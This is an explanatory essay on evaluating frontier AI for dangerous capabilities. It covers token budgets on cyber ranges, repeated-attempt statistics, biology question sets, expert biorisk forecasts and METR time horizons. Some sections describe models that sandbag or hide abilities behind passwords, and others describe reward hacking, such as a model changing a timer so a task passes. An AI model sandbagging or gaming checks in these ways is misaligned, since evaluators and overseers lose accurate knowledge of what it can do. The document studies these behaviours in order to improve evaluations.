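Some of the best evidence that the set-up changes results comes from varying token budgets. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and it was still improving at the highest budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on narrower hacking tasks, run with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Even so, an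 average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, which almost any attacker could afford.

One reason for these gains, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, is that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A small token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

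The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On AISI's hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar result from Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

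Larger budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, comparing the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, though the study used only twelve of those problems. They added about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning.

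Scores on two software engineering benchmarks rose by only 1.3 and 0.3 points, yet AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same pair. AISI's gain comes from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas published tests already allow up to about 7 million on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. A claim about whether more compute helps is therefore hard to interpret without the starting budget.

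AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This explanation fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because the models improved on it without tools. Newer models tend to gain more from extra compute than older ones. AISI estimates that hacking horizons grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same small token budget from year to year will therefore miss some of the progress.

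### Fifty attempts at 2%

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. At $10 per attempt, fifty attempts cost $500, which is also the average cost of a success ($10 / 0.02). Irregular has proposed judging whether an attack is affordable by this measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

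Independence is a strong assumption, because some models fail the same tasks every time. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million each. Their averages imply that a single short run succeeded about half the time, so ten independent runs would almost never all fail. But the ten short runs produced a success only 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one long run, because the models kept failing on the same problems. Three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On HealthBench, by contrast, splitting the budget ten ways raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Evaluators who want to know what fifty attempts would achieve should make many real attempts at each task rather than rely on the formula.

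The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker usually can, because an exploit either works or doesn't, although repeated failures may alert the defenders. Someone with fifty AI-written protocols for growing a virus can't tell which one is right without a laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised their scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they weren't.

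### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

Evaluators rarely know a model's true ability, so they can't easily tell how much of it their methods miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. Such an experiment estimates the miss rate, *m*, in the earlier formula for interpreting a failed test, though only for an artificial kind of failure.

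Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training rewards the good ones. This recovered most of the ability as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor.

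Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model did not fully recover the model's ability. Evaluators would have the same problem with a model better at hacking than anyone available to demonstrate it. Fine-tuning on a few examples also doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or a better harness. The password lock was also artificial, and the researchers installed it with the same kind of training they later used to remove it. A model that was sandbagging for its own reasons might be harder to unlock.

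*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which have extra training that diverts their internal activity away from the hidden ability. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, but activation steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity as it runs, could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

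Le and colleagues had success with a different edit. They measured the model's internal activity along a particular direction when it answered honestly, then set the activity to that value rather than adding a push. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the hidden and honest scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. A direction they found using school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But they had to supply the password to get the honest answers they measured, and an evaluator who suspected a real model of sandbagging would need another source. The edit also failed on circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning remains the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

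### When an evaluator may stop

Barnett and Thiergart claim that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. This is hard to dispute in principle, since someone could always try another harness or a larger budget. But if that possibility were enough to dismiss a result, a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test could never support releasing it.

However, luck, leaked answers and generous scoring rules can inflate a score, so not every score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A user who couldn't tell which answer was right would therefore do worse than the headline figures.

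Most claims about misuse concern an attacker with limited resources. An evaluator can try to exceed those resources and then check whether further effort still helps. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", which an evaluator would find by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelling off if the last doubling of its budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points to its score, equivalent to one point for a tenfold increase. None of the ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks had levelled off by 50 million tokens.

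Even when a model's score has levelled off, a different set-up may reveal more ability. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, but allowing repeated submissions added 14 points.

Cost can also give evaluators a reason to stop. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, the cost per success falls and then rises, because more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. If even the lowest cost is far more than the attacker could pay, the evaluator has some grounds for saying that the attack is out of reach. Almost any attacker could pay the $500 in the earlier example. Any such judgement also needs a date, because token prices fall.

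An evaluator considering an amateur attacker can reasonably stop testing when the set-up is clearly better than an amateur could build, extra budget and attempts no longer help, and the same methods work on models with hidden abilities. The conclusion is still only probable, and it needs a margin for better tools that appear after release. Evaluators have no comparable resource limit to test against for a state attacker or a model acting on its own. If performance is still rising when they run out of time or money, the result is only a lower bound, and OpenAI says reports should state this clearly.

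### What access outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can use only the techniques that the developer permits. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code doesn't specify what access evaluators should get.

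| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

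In this scheme, only white-box access includes fine-tuning, so most outside evaluators can't use the method with the strongest record on password-locked models. Black-box access can still be useful if the developer supplies a helpful-only version and turns off its filters. Seeing the model's written reasoning can also help evaluators distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

Evaluators also need time to find and fix problems with the set-up. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues describe assessments that last more than twenty working days.

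Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak a way past the safeguards, work out details of the model's design from its word probabilities, or use a helpful-only version in an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, partly with interfaces that allow deeper tests without giving evaluators the weights. OpenAI says it advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, and shares reasoning traces where they need them. The advice is probably useful, since a developer knows its model best. But developers have an interest in low scores, so evaluators shouldn't rely on that advice alone.

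### Outdated models in academic papers

Academic researchers often test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across the 12,668 papers they could rate, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

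The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because the estimated dates are too late, or because researchers careful enough to report the date also choose newer models. The lag seems to be real, but it may be only a third as large as the headline figure.

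Many papers also omit the set-up. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the particular models tested. A 2026 paper concluding that AI can't diagnose a disease may have tested GPT-4o mini without tools or web search. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model and a better set-up. But without the date, settings and tools, a reader can't judge how likely a capable model is to fail the same test.

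## Question sets and expert judgement

A question set is typically a few hundred written problems that software can mark. Question sets are the cheapest way to test whether a model knows things that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and developers use them to screen models before running slower, more expensive tests. Specialists also question models without a script, which covers some of what fixed questions miss.

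### Writing the questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that many of these questions read like a science quiz, possibly because the makers wanted to help models "unlearn" hazardous facts, not to measure practical skill. Some LAB-Bench questions are closer to laboratory work and ask the model to find an error that was inserted into a published protocol. But an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear which dangerous ability these questions measure.

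The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up from colleagues and failed experiments more than from print. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the organisation recruited virologists with nearly six years of research experience on average, and that 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

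SecureBio left a small amount of material it judged too hazardous out of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and everything in the test is standard in beneficial research. The VCT therefore measures knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind, on the assumption that a model good at one will be good at the other.

### Marking the answers

In the usual format, each VCT question lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

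For a human baseline, virologists answered only questions in areas they had named as their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the comparison.

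All-or-nothing marking may exaggerate the gap. If every question had six statements, and a test-taker had the same independent chance *q* of judging each one correctly, the score would be *q*<sup>6</sup>. The experts' score of 22.1% would then mean judging about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 87%. Real questions vary in length, and judgements within a question are related, so these figures are rough, but o3 probably wasn't twice as knowledgeable as the experts.

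It is also odd that experts did so badly in their own fields. SecureBio points out that each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists. Models seem better than individual experts at identifying that consensus, perhaps because their training data contain the views of the whole field. This is plausible, but it means the test partly measures agreement with other virologists. Virologists who score 22% can evidently still do their work, presumably by asking colleagues and trying again. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right about some of these, a model that answers every question correctly cannot get a perfect score.

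Refusals and formatting errors can make a model's score understate its knowledge. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its other sets, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. SecureBio therefore also had a helpful-only version when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, describes a smaller problem with formatting. The instructions used a dollar sign to show where the answer should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers, so the software treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking.

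Some question sets require written answers instead, which show more of a model's reasoning than a list of selected statements. In World-Class Biology, the model explains research findings in its own words. Reflection AI had three AI models mark each answer against an expert's rubric and took the majority verdict.

### Keeping the questions private

Making test questions public can distort human baselines as well as model scores. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and another public set, Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing only a sample of questions, which in this field also limits the release of hazardous details.

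*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every developer's report it examined was weak in providing examples of test material and in listing the elicitation conditions. If an example is too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the report.

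### Open-ended probing by specialists

Expert red-teaming lets a specialist follow up on vague answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. The specialist works through an imagined project with the model, asks it to justify its advice, and checks whether it identifies its own mistakes. The specialist then judges whether the advice is accurate, specific, and hard to find elsewhere. This can show that a model answers separate questions well but can't keep a long plan consistent. It can also reveal useful help that nobody thought to write a question about.

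The method is hard to standardise, though a common brief and a written rubric help. Two specialists may ask different things and reach different conclusions, and nobody can repeat the same conversation with next year's model. Specialists also know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they may get much more from the model than a novice would. The Frontier Model Forum recommends involving subject experts throughout an evaluation and seeking a range of views where there is no scientific consensus about the risk.

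Developers usually combine question sets with expert judgement. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) reports expert red-teaming alongside several question sets and other tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections.

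### From a score to a yearly risk

A developer or government still has to decide how much a high score matters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert said 0.3%. The experts' median rose to 1.5% when FRI asked them to suppose that an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

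Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but when FRI and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

To get from a test score to a risk, an expert has to estimate several things that the test doesn't measure. Roughly,

yearly risk ≈ serious attempts per year × chance of producing the pathogen × chance that it causes an epidemic.

This holds when the risk is small. Better advice mainly affects the second factor, and only for people who would otherwise have failed for lack of it. The experts may have estimated a fivefold rise in risk because they thought many people were in that position. Or they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be good at other things, such as planning an attack. If so, the early pass should have changed their estimates less than the survey suggests, because o3 may have been weaker in other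 ways than the model they had imagined.

Another answer in the same survey suggests that the experts gave the test too much weight. When FRI asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, slightly lower than their estimate for the VCT result. With only 46 experts, the difference could easily be noise, but it's hard to see why a high score on a written test should be as alarming as half of non-experts being able to make a virus. The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk in the influenza scenario, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders lowering their median estimate to 0.4%.

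In a later FRI survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Interpreting a VCT score requires judging what a novice can do with advice, and knowing virology well doesn't seem to make someone good at that.

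Before seeing the trial's results, this second group put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had by then met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The groups contained different people, the second survey defined an outbreak more broadly, and some forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. Still, I'd expect a higher estimate if forecasters believed the VCT result increased the risk fivefold. The middle half of the second group's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

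GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to set out the steps between ability and harm more explicitly. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the epidemic's assumed severity. Readers can at least dispute each assumption separately. The model also starts from what people can do in a laboratory, which a question set can't measure.

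### What a high score leaves open

Ho and Berg considered a poor result on these benchmarks good evidence that a model added little biological risk, but they found a good result highly ambiguous. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to help much with a secret one. The benchmarks were useful in this way while models still scored badly, provided that evaluators had ruled out refusals and poor elicitation as the cause.

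A high score doesn't show whether a user can carry out the model's advice, which takes manual skill that people usually learn by doing the work. An attacker also has to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. No test of a model can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

The main reply is that knowledge was what people lacked. Zhang and colleagues call expertise and tacit technical knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. Ho and Berg add that only some tacit knowledge is manual skill, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. SecureBio argues that even a novice could learn enough to ask questions like those in the VCT, because tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they get stuck. It says the test covers the problems on which they are then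 most likely to fail.

I think this reply is strongest for someone who has laboratory skills but lacks experience with viruses, and weaker for a complete novice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with access to several models scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. But models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so even on a written test the novices didn't get as much from the models as they could have. Ho and Berg thought the 2025 evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they agreed with Anthropic's decision to add protections, because the tests could no longer rule this out.

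### Question sets in 2026 system cards

Ho and Berg found that most public question sets on biology were close to saturation in 2025, but the VCT was an exception. VCT scores have since risen further above the human baseline. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54%. The test can still show some differences between models, but it no longer helps much in judging whether they have reached expert level.

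Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models on four question sets. It used only the text questions from a revised version of the VCT, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Test | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
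| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The VCT reference is the experts' accuracy. The other references are scores that SecureBio says are higher than the median or mean expert score. Every model beat the reference on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, so neither test could screen out any of them. The top five models on the human pathogen test scored within one percentage point of each other, which is far too close for a 100-question test to rank them.

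Reflection AI concluded that Beam added no material biological risk beyond comparable open-weight models. It based this conclusion on the results, together with agent tasks, refusal tests and a small trial with human users. Beam refused 64.6% of a separate set of 398 high-risk requests, the second-highest rate of the thirteen models. This offers limited protection, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train its refusals away, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

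Anthropic's reports have also moved away from claiming that a model lacks a capability. In February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, the company warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift in emphasis from results that rule a capability in or out to an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

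Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable when a dangerous capability is already widely available, since one more similar model may change little. But the comparison doesn't show that the existing models are safe. And if developers compare each new model only with the latest ones, many small increases in capability can add up to a large one without any single release counting as a material change.

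## Agent tasks and time horizons

Some of the harms that developers worry about would require a model to carry out a long series of connected actions. Agent tasks test this ability, which question sets can't measure. To automate AI research, for example, a model would have to write code, run experiments, work out what went wrong and try something else, perhaps for days.

A pass rate on such tasks means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures difficulty by how long each task takes a skilled person. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this measure strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely completed tasks that took more than about four hours. They seemed to struggle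 more with carrying out many steps in sequence than with any single step. METR therefore summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability.

### Timing people and running models

The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that software can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who attempt them are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended highly ranked universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and try to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the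 geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five.

METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because a contractor starts without knowing the project. It suggests reading a "two-hour task" as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. But the times exclude failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In the original study, people had to stop after eight hours. If ten people attempted a task, four finished in about five hours and six ran out of time, the recorded length would be about five hours, even though most of the ten needed more than eight.

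Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample was very small and came from METR's own network. If those people worked unusually fast, the tasks and the models' time horizons would both look shorter, so this bias wouldn't necessarily make the models look more capable. The small sample is harder to dismiss, because when only two or three people finish a task, one slow attempt can change its recorded length considerably.

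To test a model, METR first tries different harnesses on a small development set and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about a thousand runs in all, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software breaks and some tasks need repair.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Evaluators also can't create a long task by adding up short ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

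### From pass rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each task length:

P(success) = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the probability of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts β from that expression.

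Take a model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6. It has a σ(1.2) = 77% chance on a one-hour task and a σ(−0.6) = 35% chance on an eight-hour task. To find its 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/*t*) = ln(0.8/0.2)/β = 1.386/0.6 = 2.31.

So *t* is *h* divided by 2<sup>2.31</sup>, or about five, which gives 48 minutes. Higher reliability shortens the horizon quickly:

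| Chance of success | Horizon when *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | About 70 seconds |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and the result would depend heavily on whether a few of those tasks were broken.

The gap between reliability levels can be even wider in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.4. The model's 50% horizon was the longest METR had published at the time, but its 80% horizon was no longer than those of some older models.

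Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve itself. According to a METR (2026) note on modelling choices, the fit is very sensitive to performance on the easiest tasks. If a strong model fails a two-minute task, perhaps because of a formatting error, the curve becomes shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the worked example, changes of that size would narrow the gap by reducing the 50% horizon from 4 hours to about 2.6 hours and raising the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 1.6 hours.

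A model's measured time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks, since tasks of the same length differ in subject and messiness. METR says the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, and its confidence intervals include this. Leaving out the public tasks usually makes little difference, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had scored well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

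Two models with the same horizon may also fail in different ways. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

### The shortage of hard tasks

To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. In January METR (2026) introduced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

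Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

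For example, suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is again 0.6. A model with a 32-hour horizon should pass about 65% of those tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon should pass about 77%. If there are ten such tasks, the expected difference is roughly one pass. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, even though one horizon is twice the other.

METR released new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

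In practice, researchers have to use estimates for tasks this long. Paying three people $150 an hour to attempt a 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some of them would fail. The earlier suite already used expert estimates, or times from quality checks, for tasks without reliable human results. But if the long tasks really take half as long as the experts think, the models' horizons at that length are also about half as long as they appear.

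The November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in METR's first paper. At the faster rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, rather than a little over threefold. If experts overestimated how long every task takes by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. But if they overestimated the longest tasks by more than the others, it would look too short, because the newest models' horizons are the ones that depend on those tasks.

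Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful, although press accounts of that result differ. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both abilities matter for automating AI research, since a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether an argument from the results is sound.

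This weakness fits evidence from outside METR. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to do better in them. METR's horizons also come mostly from tasks that software can check, so they probably track the area where models are improving fastest. A claim about AI research as a whole needs evidence from tasks that are harder to mark.

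### When a model cheats

If a task asks a model to make a program run twice as fast, and the model instead changes the timer to report half the true time, the scoring software records a pass. This is called reward hacking, and it means a pass may not reflect real effort on the intended task. How METR treats such runs can matter more than any detail of the curve.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after human reviewers rejected some runs that had been counted as successes.

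GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on the scoring rule that no single figure was very informative. METR's estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate, counting it as success gives the highest, and an intermediate rule, such as excluding the suspect runs, gives a result between them. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than sixteen months of progress.

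The rules can give different results for the same task. For example, a model might attempt a task six times, passing once and failing twice without cheating, and cheating on the other three attempts.

| Treatment of the three runs with cheating | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| Leave them out | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Count them as successes | 4 of 6, or 67% |

The odds of passing are ten times higher under the last rule (2:1) than under the first (1:5). If cheating raised the odds this much at every task length, and β stayed at 0.6, the horizon would become about 14 times longer. So a model could show a gap as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's without cheating on every run, but it would have to cheat often.

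None of the rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure best measures what the model did, but it may understate what the model could do, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of the intended ability. The cautious course for a developer that wants to claim a model lacks a dangerous capability is to close the loophole and rerun the task. If there isn't time, the developer should report the range of results under the different rules.

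METR looks for cheating in two stages. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people flag others. Several human reviewers then read the flagged transcripts and decide whether to change the scores. They need a clear rule for borderline cases. For example, a model that downloads an existing program instead of writing one may have cheated, or may have done what a sensible engineer would do, depending on what the instructions allowed. The same rule should apply to the people whose completion times set the task's length.

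Using several reviewers is a check, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Evaluators can measure agreement by having two people judge the same transcripts independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, as they would for an automated grader. They can also slip in transcripts known to contain cheating and count how many the reviewers catch. Neither check covers runs that nobody flagged, so evaluators also have to read a random sample of passing runs that appear clean.

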